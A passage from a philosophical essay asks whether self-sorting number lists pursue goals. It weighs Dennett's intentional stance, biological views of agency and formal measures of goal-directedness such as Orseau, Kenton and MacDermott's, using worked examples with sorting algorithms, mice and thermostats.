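The bacteria in Lee and McShea's data swam towards a chemical they can't digest, which suggests that they follow a chemical signal rather than food. This isn't a proper version of the rat test, because nobody first gave the bacteria experience of the chemical and then reduced its value.

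Bubble sort and insertion sort failed the control modelled on the cuttlefish experiment because they made the same swap even when it could no longer lead to a gain. In selection sort, a number does change its target when a swap fails, but the change is always the same and involves no learning.

### Animals with conflicting purposes

Evolutionary biologists speak of goals in another sense when they say, for example, that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha explains that this is a way of saying why natural selection favoured the behaviour, not a claim about what goes on inside a bee. It treats the whole bee as an agent trying to pass on its genes, in this case through the queen's offspring, which are its siblings.

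Okasha argues that describing an animal as pursuing a goal is useful only if its traits serve a single overall purpose. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, which helps the parasite complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still serves the ant, so a biologist who treats everything it does as a means to one goal will misunderstand it.

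In some of Zhang and colleagues' lists, half the numbers followed a rule for sorting into ascending order and half followed a rule for descending order. We can describe two groups with opposing goals, but no single goal explains what the whole list does. An ordinary list, whose numbers all follow one rule, has no such conflict. That doesn't show that the list has a goal, because a hundred balls rolling into the same bowl have no such conflict either.

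Okasha also questions whether the earlier debate was about something that exists. A tadpole becoming a frog and a salmon returning to its stream both reliably reach an endpoint, but we learn nothing about one by studying how the other works. Perhaps people group such processes together only because they all look like deliberate action. If so, no definition will fit every case, and it is more useful to say which features a particular system has.

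### Whose goal is it?

Jaeger, the biologist who called Levin's framework lame, argues that no algorithm has goals of its own. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) is mainly about large language models, but its argument applies equally to sorting code. Jaeger holds that organisms make themselves. A cell produces its own proteins and membranes and maintains the conditions they need to work. Its first goal is therefore to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its goals, instructions and data from people, so at most it acts on their behalf.

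On this view a bacterium is an agent, although Jaeger doesn't think it has intentions. It swims towards food to stay alive, whereas the ball, the thermostat and the sorting list have nothing comparable at stake.

This is a clear difference between a bacterium and a program, but it concerns only where goals come from. A soldier ordered to take a hill didn't choose that goal, yet he may pursue it with great ingenuity. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy. Someone could agree with him that no program sets its own goals and still ask whether the sorting list pursues the one it was given.

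In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne doubt that the idea of agency is useful even for studying organisms. They criticise biologists and philosophers who claim that all living things engage in goal-directed, self-determining activity that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that feedback mechanisms produced by natural selection explain the same behaviour better, and that talk of agency has not led to better experiments. If they are right, we can describe how a bacterium follows a gradient without first deciding whether it is an agent.

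Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, defend a stricter idea of goal-directed behaviour. They require the system to start an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances along the way, and finish by registering success or giving up for a good reason.

The requirement about finishing helps here because it distinguishes stopping from succeeding. A ball stops when friction has used up its energy, whereas a thermostat turns the heater off because the room has reached the set temperature. In selection sort, a number stops making comparisons once it is at its target position, which is at least a simple way of registering success. In bubble sort, the swaps end when no pair that can move is out of order, but nothing registers that the list is finished.

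### The criteria side by side

The table assumes that a single number's goal is to be in order with its neighbours and that the whole list's goal is ascending order. Both columns are for bubble sort unless they mention another rule. The whole list mainly meets criteria that the ball also meets, or that the programmer's choice is enough to satisfy. The single number is more like the thermostat, because it checks for an error and acts to remove it.

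| Criterion | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat and heater | Swimming bacterium | Single number | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error signal controls the behaviour | Only on a loose reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; partly under insertion sort |
| It reaches the goal from many starting points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless frozen cells block it | Yes, unless frozen cells block it |
| Disturbance and response could vary separately | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless code counts as natural law | Yes, unless code counts as natural law |
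| It registers that it has fallen short | No | Yes | It registers a falling concentration, not missing food | Yes | No |
| An inner state represents the goal | No | Yes, the setting | Doubtful | Only under selection sort, as a target position | No |
| Selection or design explains the behaviour | No | Yes, design | Yes, natural selection | Yes, design | Yes for order, no for clustering |
| Persistence and plasticity, as Lee and McShea measure them | 1 and 1 in syrup | Not measured | About 0.04, and 0.50 to 0.71 | Not measured | 1 and 1 by inversions without frozen cells; lower persistence by sortedness |
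| It responds when the outcome loses value | No | Yes, if someone lowers the setting | Not properly tested | No | No |
| It learns when the act stops working | No | No | Not tested | No | No |
| It sets its own goals, in Jaeger's sense | No | No | Yes | No | No |

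## If a goal description predicts well, is the goal real?

In Daniel Dennett's view, if someone reliably predicts what a system will do next by treating it as an agent with goals, there is no further question about whether the goals are real. He starts with the person making the prediction, whereas the criteria in the last section mostly concern the system's mechanism, behaviour or history.

### Three stances

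*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature to work out what will happen in its circuits. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended and follow the instructions in its program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs about where the pieces are and a desire to win, and predict that it will probably make the best move available.

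The design stance and the intentional stance save work but add risks. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips, but we will be wrong if it is broken. The intentional stance also assumes the design is good, so our prediction can fail if a poor chess program misses the best move. Dennett says only the physical stance lets us predict a breakdown, unless someone designed the machine to break down. Even so, he thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict by following the program, so an opponent had to ask what the machine would want to do.

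Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably and extensively predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. He applies this approach, the intentional stance, to people, clams and thermostats, and to a small extent to lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning wants the best way to the ground, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better path.

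If a goal is real whenever describing it predicts well, then everything seems to have goals. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

Another worry is that goals would then exist only for observers who can't predict behaviour from physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. A Martian could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares. It would still have missed something real if it did not realise that countless other movements would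 have placed the same order.

### The glider

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say exactly what such a Martian misses. Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots, each black or white. We can always send it by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 binary digits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions, which takes fewer digits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has found that description.

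His main example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. All the cells change together at each tick of a clock, following four rules.

- A cell that is on goes off if fewer than two of its neighbours are on.
- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on.
- A cell that is on goes off if more than three of its neighbours are on.
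- A cell that is off goes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

Here is what these rules do to a shape known as a glider.

```
Tick 0    Tick 1    Tick 2    Tick 3    Tick 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

After four ticks the same shape is one cell lower and one cell further to the right. No cell has moved, and the rules don't mention gliders, but anyone familiar with gliders can predict that after 400 ticks this one will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right. Using the rules instead would mean working out 400 grids. The quick prediction is riskier, because other live cells in the glider's path can destroy it.

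Dennett's definition doesn't quite explain why gliders are useful in the Game of Life. The four rules and the starting grid already determine everything that will happen, and they take very little space to write down, so describing gliders hardly shortens the complete record. It does shorten the calculation, and Dennett's argument about the game relies mostly on that.

A goal description can vastly reduce the calculation needed to make a prediction. In principle, gliders and other shapes in the Game of Life can form a working computer, and that computer could play chess against itself. Someone who recognised this could predict the next stream of gliders by working out White's best move. Otherwise, Dennett estimates, they would have to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

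Both the glider and the chess player are real patterns by Dennett's standard, but only the chess player gives us a reason to talk about goals, because we can predict where the glider will be without attributing a goal to it. Showing that a pattern is real therefore isn't enough to show that it is a goal.

### Purposes in the observer's description

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, deny that even living things have purposes. They define a living system as one that continually produces its own components, and call this self-production autopoiesis. To explain how such a system is organised, we describe how its components are related and how they interact. Each state then follows from the conditions that produce it, so a purpose would explain nothing further. On their view, purposes belong to an observer's description of the system as part of some larger context, and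 living things themselves are "purposeless systems".

Jaeger also starts from self-production, but he attributes to the cell a goal of its own. He could agree with Maturana and Varela about everything that happens in the cell. They want an explanation to mention only what produces the next state, while he is more interested in what the cell's activity achieves for the cell.

Maturana and Varela accept that talk of purpose can direct a listener's attention. They also say that predicting a machine's future state means running through its successive states in the mind, faster than the machine does. This describes someone predicting a glider poorly, since she skips the 400 grids instead of running through them.

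Dennett thinks a predictive pattern also has causal power, which we can test by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. Suppose a restaurant puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window. The sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will understand it, and changing the colour of its letters will matter less than changing its meaning. Maturana and Varela could answer that only processes in people's bodies make them come in. That may well be true, but we would still need to know what the sign means to predict the size of the crowd.

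The psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, raised a similar question about organisation. *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947) noted that many people denied that a machine could be fully determinate and still change its own organisation. *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (Ashby, 1962) argued that a system's organisation depends partly on the observer's viewpoint. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook entry, he even claimed that there is no such thing as self-organisation. By organisation he meant the rule that takes a system from one state to the next. If that rule seems to change, something else changed it, and an observer who includes that other thing in the system gets a larger rule that stays the same.

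A list that sorts itself changes the order of its numbers but not the rules by which they move, so it does not reorganise itself in Ashby's strict sense.

Ashby also imagined a computer filled with random digits. It repeatedly multiplies two of them and replaces one with the last digit of the product. Any number times an even number is even, so the even digits spread. Zero times anything is zero, so eventually the zeros take over. Ashby described this as a struggle in which the zeros exterminate their rivals. We can predict the outcome from that description, even though the program only multiplies and replaces digits.

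### Light takes the quickest path

Physics has a much older example. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat showed that we can predict how light bends when it enters water by assuming it takes the quickest path.

Light travels about three-quarters as fast in water as in air. Suppose a lamp hangs one metre above a pond, and a fish is one metre below the surface and two metres to the side. A straight line from the lamp to the fish would enter the water one metre along. The quickest path enters about 1.27 metres along, so more of it is in air, and it takes about 1 percent less time. The light that reaches the fish follows this path. A lifeguard who runs faster than she swims can also save time by running further along the beach before entering the water.

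Nobody supposes that light compares routes the way the lifeguard can. In 1662 Claude Clerselier, a follower of Descartes, objected to Fermat that such a principle could not cause anything in nature. Physicists now explain the path by treating light as a wave. Waves that travel close to the quickest path arrive in step and reinforce one another, while those on other paths mostly cancel out.

We also make mistakes if we assume that light always takes the fastest path. With some curved mirrors, light takes a slower path than those on either side. The accurate principle is that a small change in the path makes almost no difference to the time. This covers both the pond and the mirror, but it isn't a goal that a traveller would have.

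### What Friston was willing to license

Levin brought up this example when he discussed the sorting lists with Friston. Light contains no mechanism for calculating which path is best, and the sorting code contains no instruction to cluster or to delay gratification. He asked how we should interpret things that happen without a mechanism for them.

Friston calls his answer deflationary. He says that a principle such as least action, a relative of Fermat's principle, describes how a system behaves and lets us work out its mechanics. The mechanics may then acquire a teleology, or purpose, "in conversation, but only in conversation". He says the same of his free energy principle, calling it "just a description" of systems that organise themselves. These quotations come from an automatic transcript that Friston and colleagues published, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

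Friston thinks the principle can "license" a purposeful reading of the sorting lists. This reading would treat each number as a separate thing with a boundary, which senses its neighbours' values and acts by displaying its own. We could then say that the number 62 believes it belongs in a certain place and moves until what it senses agrees with that belief. Friston adds that nobody needs this reading to simulate the process, and that he had invented many of these ideas on the spot.

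It is easy to justify describing a system as if it had a goal. Friston's own examples include the planets, whose motion we can describe as massive bodies being attracted to one another. If the same justification applies to both planets and sorting lists, it isn't evidence that either has a goal.

Friston also suggests looking for an energy function, a quantity that is lowest when the list is in order. The number of inversions, or pairs in the wrong order, is one such function. As bubble sort turns 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, the count goes 3, 2, 1, 0. Friston suggests that the function might be as simple as the sum of squared differences between neighbours, but that sum doesn't work, because it is already at its minimum of 2 for 3, 2, 1 and goes 2, 5, 5, 2 during the sort. As with the ball in syrup, though, having an energy function doesn't show that the list is pursuing order.

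Friston was more encouraging when Levin asked whether clustering could be a hidden motivation. Adam Goldstein, who was also in the conversation, had pointed out that clusters make a list easier to describe, because we can record a run of numbers that follow the same rule together. This is close to Dennett's test. At the peak aggregation value of 0.72, recording which rule each of 100 numbers follows would take about 86 binary digits, compared with 100 for a random mix. The clusters are therefore a real pattern, though a faint one. But the black bars in Dennett's picture are a much clearer pattern, and nobody thinks the dots were motivated to form them.

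### Levin's scale

Levin's own proposal depends less on how we choose to talk. He ranks systems by which tools best predict and control them, from rewiring at one end to giving reasons at the other, and calls this ranking the axis of persuadability. The closer a system is to the reasons end, the less you need to know about its internal workings to influence it.

This view owes a lot to Dennett, but it requires control as well as prediction. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't change it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 22 degrees and sees the room warm up has better evidence that "the thermostat is trying to reach 22 degrees" is a useful description than someone who has only watched.

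It is hard to say where sorting lists belong on the scale. Suppose a program sorts a list in ascending order and we want descending order instead. If the code swaps a number with its left-hand neighbour whenever the neighbour is larger, we have to rewrite that rule, which is like rewiring a machine. If the code stores the sort direction in a variable, we only have to change the variable, which is more like turning a dial. The two programs make exactly the same swaps until we change them.

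Levin could reply that the programs do differ, because one gives us a tool that the other lacks. That is fair if the scale is a guide for engineers. But then a list's position on the scale reflects how the programmer wrote the code, and it can change even when what the list does stays the same.

### What does "it is trying to be sorted" predict?

Suppose the numbers from 1 to 100 start in random order and follow the bubble-sort rule, with none of them frozen. Someone who says that the list is trying to be sorted can correctly predict, without looking at it, that it will end in order from 1 to 100. Someone who predicts the result by applying the rule step by step has to work through about 2,475 swaps on average. If we shuffle the list halfway through, the first person's prediction will still be correct.

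She has also noticed that thousands of different sequences of swaps would lead to the same result, much as the stockbroker could have placed the same order in many ways. We can miss this by watching individual swaps.

However, the design stance leads to the same prediction with no extra work. Once we know that the program sorts lists, we already know that the list will end up sorted. In chess, knowing that a program's job is to win doesn't tell us its next move. We also have to work out which move would help it win, and this reasoning makes the intentional stance useful.

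The goal does not help much in predicting the next swap either. In a random list of 100 numbers, about half of the 99 neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, and swapping any of them would be a step towards the goal. To predict which pair will swap, we need the rules and the order in which the numbers act. From those we can predict everything that the goal predicts and a good deal more, so the goal's only advantage is that it can save us work.

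It also leads to wrong predictions if a number can't move. Suppose the number in position 51 is immovable, and we have to bet on which number will end up in position 25. If the list is trying to be sorted, we should bet on 25. But bubble sort sorts each side of the immovable number separately, and the 50 numbers on the left are a random selection, so the number in position 25 will typically be about 50.

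If one randomly chosen number in a randomly ordered list of 100 cannot move, bubble sort will sort the whole list only about once in 5,000 runs.

Perhaps the list has a more modest goal, which is to get as close to order (to have as few inversions) as it can with the swaps that the rule allows between two numbers. This description fits bubble sort, which removes every inversion it can without crossing a wall, but it doesn't fit insertion sort.

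| Starting list | Rule | Prediction from the modest goal | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3, none frozen | Bubble | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3, 2, 1, with 2 immovable | Bubble | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, with 2 immovable | Selection | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, with 1 immovable | Bubble | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, with 1 immovable | Insertion | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |

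In the last row, nothing stands between 4 and 3, and swapping them would bring the list closer to order. But under insertion sort, 3 can't swap until 2 and 1 are in order, and they never will be. We could predict this correctly by adding that 3 believes it must wait until the numbers on its left are in order. But that would copy the rule into the list's supposed beliefs, which is how we made the lectern predictable.

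The intentional stance fails when something is frozen, but that isn't necessarily an objection to it, because Dennett never expected it to predict breakdowns. We don't expect to predict what happens to someone during a stroke from what she wants, and we don't conclude that she never wanted anything.

But this defence creates a problem for Zhang and colleagues, who used frozen numbers to find out whether the lists could deal with obstacles. If a frozen number is an obstacle in an agent's way, the agent's goal should help us predict what it does there. If it is a breakdown of the agent itself, the failed prediction is excusable, but then the experiment doesn't test how the list solves problems.

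### Two readings of the result

A defender of Dennett should say that order is a real pattern in the behaviour of these lists. Whether it is also a goal depends on whether we learn anything from the intentional stance that we don't learn from the design stance. In these examples we don't, so the defender has little reason to use the intentional stance.

She might still allow the list a very thin goal, like a thermostat's. Dennett calls the thermostat about the simplest case we could take seriously. The same device could control the water level in a tank, so its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature. He imagines making them more definitely about temperature by adding eyes that notice shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel. The published lists have no such additions, and a sorting rule works equally well whether its numbers stand for heights or prices.

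The defender would also have to choose whose goal it is. We can say that the whole list wants to be in order, or that each number wants to be in order with its neighbours. Under bubble sort, the description of individual numbers is more accurate when there are walls, but it only restates the rule, so it saves no work. Dennett accepts that two people may see different patterns in the same data and both do well by betting on them. He thinks there may then be no further fact about which of them is right.

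Critics want more than successful prediction. As Dennett describes him, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in someone's behaviour also appears, more clearly, in the structures of their brain. Under bubble sort, nothing in the list corresponds to the order of the whole, so a critic like Fodor would say that reaching that order isn't a real goal, however well we predict the list's behaviour. *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* examines the view that beliefs don't strictly exist but that we can't in practice do without talking about them, whereas we can easily describe how a list is sorted without mentioning beliefs or goals.

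Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much of a realist Dennett is, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. A short program can check whether a list is in order. It is less clear what a program would look for to check whether the list is trying to be in order, since under bubble sort it would find only comparisons between neighbours.

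The defender and the critic can therefore both do without the goal here, for different reasons. They would disagree about the chess player in the Game of Life. The defender can point to the trillions of cells she doesn't have to calculate, while a critic like Fodor would still ask whether any arrangement of gliders represents checkmate.

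## Can goal-directedness be measured without assuming it?

Dennett compares how well we can predict a system by supposing it has a goal with how well we can predict it in other ways, but he gives no formula for the comparison. Several computer scientists have since proposed formulas, all of which need inputs such as a list of possible goals or a decision about which events count as the system's choices. If those inputs already determine the answer, we learn nothing new from the calculation.

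### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device responds to its situation by a fixed rule. An agent does what best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. They treat the two as equally likely to begin with and then apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

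P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over a list of goals. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over a list of rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device on their list chooses its move based on what is in the next square and which way it last moved, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. Each agent has the goal of reaching either the red, green, blue or magenta balloon.

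Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so lower is better. If one explanation scores 1 lower than another, the path was about 2.7 times as probable under the first.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
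| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, but only just |
| Changed balloons on the way, if agents must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changed balloons on the way, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

The straight run to the magenta balloon was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. Someone who had thought the triangle was a thousand times more likely to be a device than an agent would now consider the two about equally likely. People who disagree about the starting odds will still get the factor of 940 if they use the same two lists.

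Changing the lists can reverse the result, as the last two rows show. The triangle took the same path in both, and only the agents' freedom to change goals differed. The wall-follower raises a similar doubt, because it counted as a device but following walls was not one of the four goals. If it had been, the result might have been much closer.

Orseau and colleagues also consider every rule and every goal that a computer could handle, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The result then depends on whether long computations count against an explanation. If they don't, a device's rule can include a program that works out what an agent would do, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed what describing that program adds. If long computations count against devices but planning doesn't count against agents, everything may look like an agent. The researchers suggest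 giving goals less weight to compensate, but someone has to choose how much less.

They place the thermostat on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A number that follows bubble sort seems borderline too. We can describe it as swapping when it is out of order with a neighbour, or as trying to be in order with its neighbours. Both descriptions are short and predict the same swaps.

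### What if the action had a different effect?

A rock that happens to fit a pipe may stop the water as well as a plug made for the purpose. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake this rock for an agent. They propose instead that a system is an agent if it would behave differently when its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

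Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, heading left becomes the better choice, with a 0.7 probability of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to get used to the ice should therefore change direction.

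The same method can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

This test resembles the test of whether a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food. A thermostat fails both tests. If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

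The list 2, 4, 1, 3 fails the test too. In the control modelled on the cuttlefish experiment, 2 and 3 were frozen, and 4 and 1 still swapped although this could only lower sortedness. The list by itself is therefore not an agent that pursues sortedness. The list together with its programmers may pass, because they would probably have written a different rule. Clustering by algotype fails even with the programmers included, since they would not have rewritten the rules to bring back clusters they had not asked for.

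The method can also find an agent in a whole system that it doesn't find in the parts. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program made of a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. A detailed diagram of the program shows two agents with different aims. The actor follows the critic's ratings, and the critic tries to make its predictions match the reward. If we leave the critic's workings out of the diagram, we find a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

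This is a useful precedent for anyone who thinks that a group can have a goal that none of its members has. The sorting list still doesn't qualify as an agent, because neither the individual numbers nor the list as a whole adapts. The method can also miscount agents. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake that future work should correct.

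### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded score, based on how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

That requires a model of how something with the goal would behave. Perfect success would be too strict, because a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. So for every level of success they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. Randomness in this sense is called entropy, and they name their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice, the model gives action d in situation s the probability

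m(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′, s))

U is how good the result is according to the goal, and the sum covers all the available actions d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is then

score = max over β of the average of [ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, we add up the terms in square brackets before averaging.

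Suppose cheese appears to a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The model fits best when it also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which happens at β = ln 2. The average of ln m is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. One that always turns left scores 0.

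Multiplying every value of U by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the score unchanged. The score is 0 for any goal the system can't affect.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares with a cliff along the top. They calculated the best route to the goal, allowing for a wind that sometimes blew the traveller upwards. Following this route scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 16.8 when it covered three squares and 18.9 when it covered four. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

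MacDermott and colleagues then let a neural network search for the goal that best explained the same behaviour. The score now stayed between 32 and 36 for every size of goal, because the traveller always headed for the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal than the one they had set explained its behaviour better.

We have to limit which goals we allow. If goals can concern the actions themselves, any system that behaves without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

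### Should the 4 swap or stay?

We can now score a single move in the list 2, 4, 1, 3. Suppose it is the 4's turn, and it can either swap with the 1 or stay. After that, one swap happens on each turn until the list is sorted. The bubble-sort rule makes the 4 swap.

With two options, the score is 0.69 if swapping leads to a better result than staying, and 0 if the results are equally good. It is also 0.69 if swapping leads to a worse result, because reliably making the worst choice is no more likely to be an accident than reliably making the best one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could add a minus sign in that case, and the last column includes it.

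| Goal | If the 4 swaps | If it stays for one turn | Score | Score with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few inversions after one turn | 2 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| High sortedness after one turn | 50% | 75% | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| High sortedness after two turns | 75% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| High sortedness after three turns | 100% | 75% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| High final sortedness | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The 4 makes the same swap in every row. The swap is the best choice if the goal is fewer inversions and the worst if the goal is sortedness after one turn. If the goal is final sortedness, the choice makes no difference, because the list ends up in order either way. We can describe the swap as giving up something now for more later only if we measure sortedness after two or three turns. After one turn there is no gain yet, and after four the list would be just as sorted if the 4 had waited.

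The score also depends on what "stay" means. If the 4 were excluded from every swap for the rest of the run, the list would remain at 75%, and swapping would score 0.69 for final sortedness too.

A single list can't show whether the 4 is responding to its neighbour, since a number that always swapped would get the same scores here. If we instead average over many lists in which the number and its neighbour are in the right order half the time, a number that follows the rule still scores 0.69 for fewer inversions after one turn, while one that always swaps scores 0. We can therefore use the formula to find out whether a number's moves depend on the order of the pair, which we didn't build into it.

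The measure can't show whether the 4 had a choice. We supplied the option of staying, which the rule never allows. We could likewise say that the ball sinking through syrup chooses at each moment between going up and going down. Because it always goes down, it would get the maximum score for the goal of being lower. But it fails the test Kenton and colleagues propose, since it would keep sinking even if that no longer brought it closer to the supposed goal.

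We also can't infer a distant goal from a high score for a near one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, then, allowing any goal about either time, the system scores at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. The 4, for example, scores 0.69 for the state of the list after one turn but 0 for the final state.

### Looking inside the system

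In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure goal-directedness without specifying the goal. They compare how probable a system's behaviour would be if it had been optimised for a randomly chosen goal with how probable it would be if the behaviour itself had been chosen at random. They train a classifier to estimate the ratio of these probabilities from examples rather than calculating it directly.

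One test used 10,000 small generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue that behaviour had been optimised was how rarely it involved staying in the same state. This clue fits poorly with a goal such as sorting a list, where success means stopping.

They also trained some language models to predict every word fragment in a text and others to predict only one or a few chosen at random. Their classifier could often tell from a model's internal activity how it had been trained. They treat training on fewer fragments as more goal-directed, by analogy with a goal that is rewarded in only a few situations, because pursuing such a goal should require considering consequences far in the future.

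Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find goals inside a system like this. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers learned in training). The classifier did no better than chance. Goals are hard to read from weights because very different weights can do the same job, but this result is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, whose classifier examined the activity of language models rather than their weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that their own classifiers may have been unsuited to the task.

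According to MacDermott and colleagues' summary, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor argue that whether a machine is an agent depends on whether we can interpret its internal state as beliefs about things it can't observe directly.

Suppose one bag contains two red balls for every blue one, and another contains two blue for every red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. A machine has a dial that starts at 0 and goes up by one for each red ball and down by one for each blue one. We can interpret the dial as a belief about which bag was picked, because each red ball doubles the odds that it is the mostly red one, and each blue ball halves them. A reading of 3 means odds of 8 to 1. If the dial could go no higher than 3, this interpretation would fail at the next red ball, because the odds would double but the reading would stay the same.

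In selection sort, a number's target position can similarly be interpreted as a belief. If no cells are frozen and no values repeat, a target of position 3 can mean that at least two other numbers are smaller. The target moves right by one when a smaller number already occupies that position, which updates the belief correctly. But the target also moves right when a frozen cell blocks a swap, even though the blocked swap gives no information about how many other numbers are smaller.

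### No cheese, narrower goals and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard's main objections are to measures based on behaviour, especially MacDermott and colleagues' formula. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where searching everywhere does no better than wandering about. They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

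They claim that the definition is too permissive, because anything would count as directed towards whatever it can't affect. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that the formula gives 0 when there is no cheese. Their remaining objection is that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so the searching mouse and the wandering mouse score the same.

That is correct, but it matters less if we treat the score as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues do. They say that a system may be goal-directed even when that evidence is lacking. We can find out which mouse was searching by putting cheese back in the grid, but we can't run the same test on the knight because we can't put a Grail where he might find it.

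A harder problem is how narrowly to specify the goal. The mouse may want cheese in general, this piece of cheese, the protein in it or just an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always add another condition to a goal, and it is hard to say in general which version a system is pursuing. Experiments can rule out some versions, as the candle under the thermostat's sensor did, but others will always remain untested.

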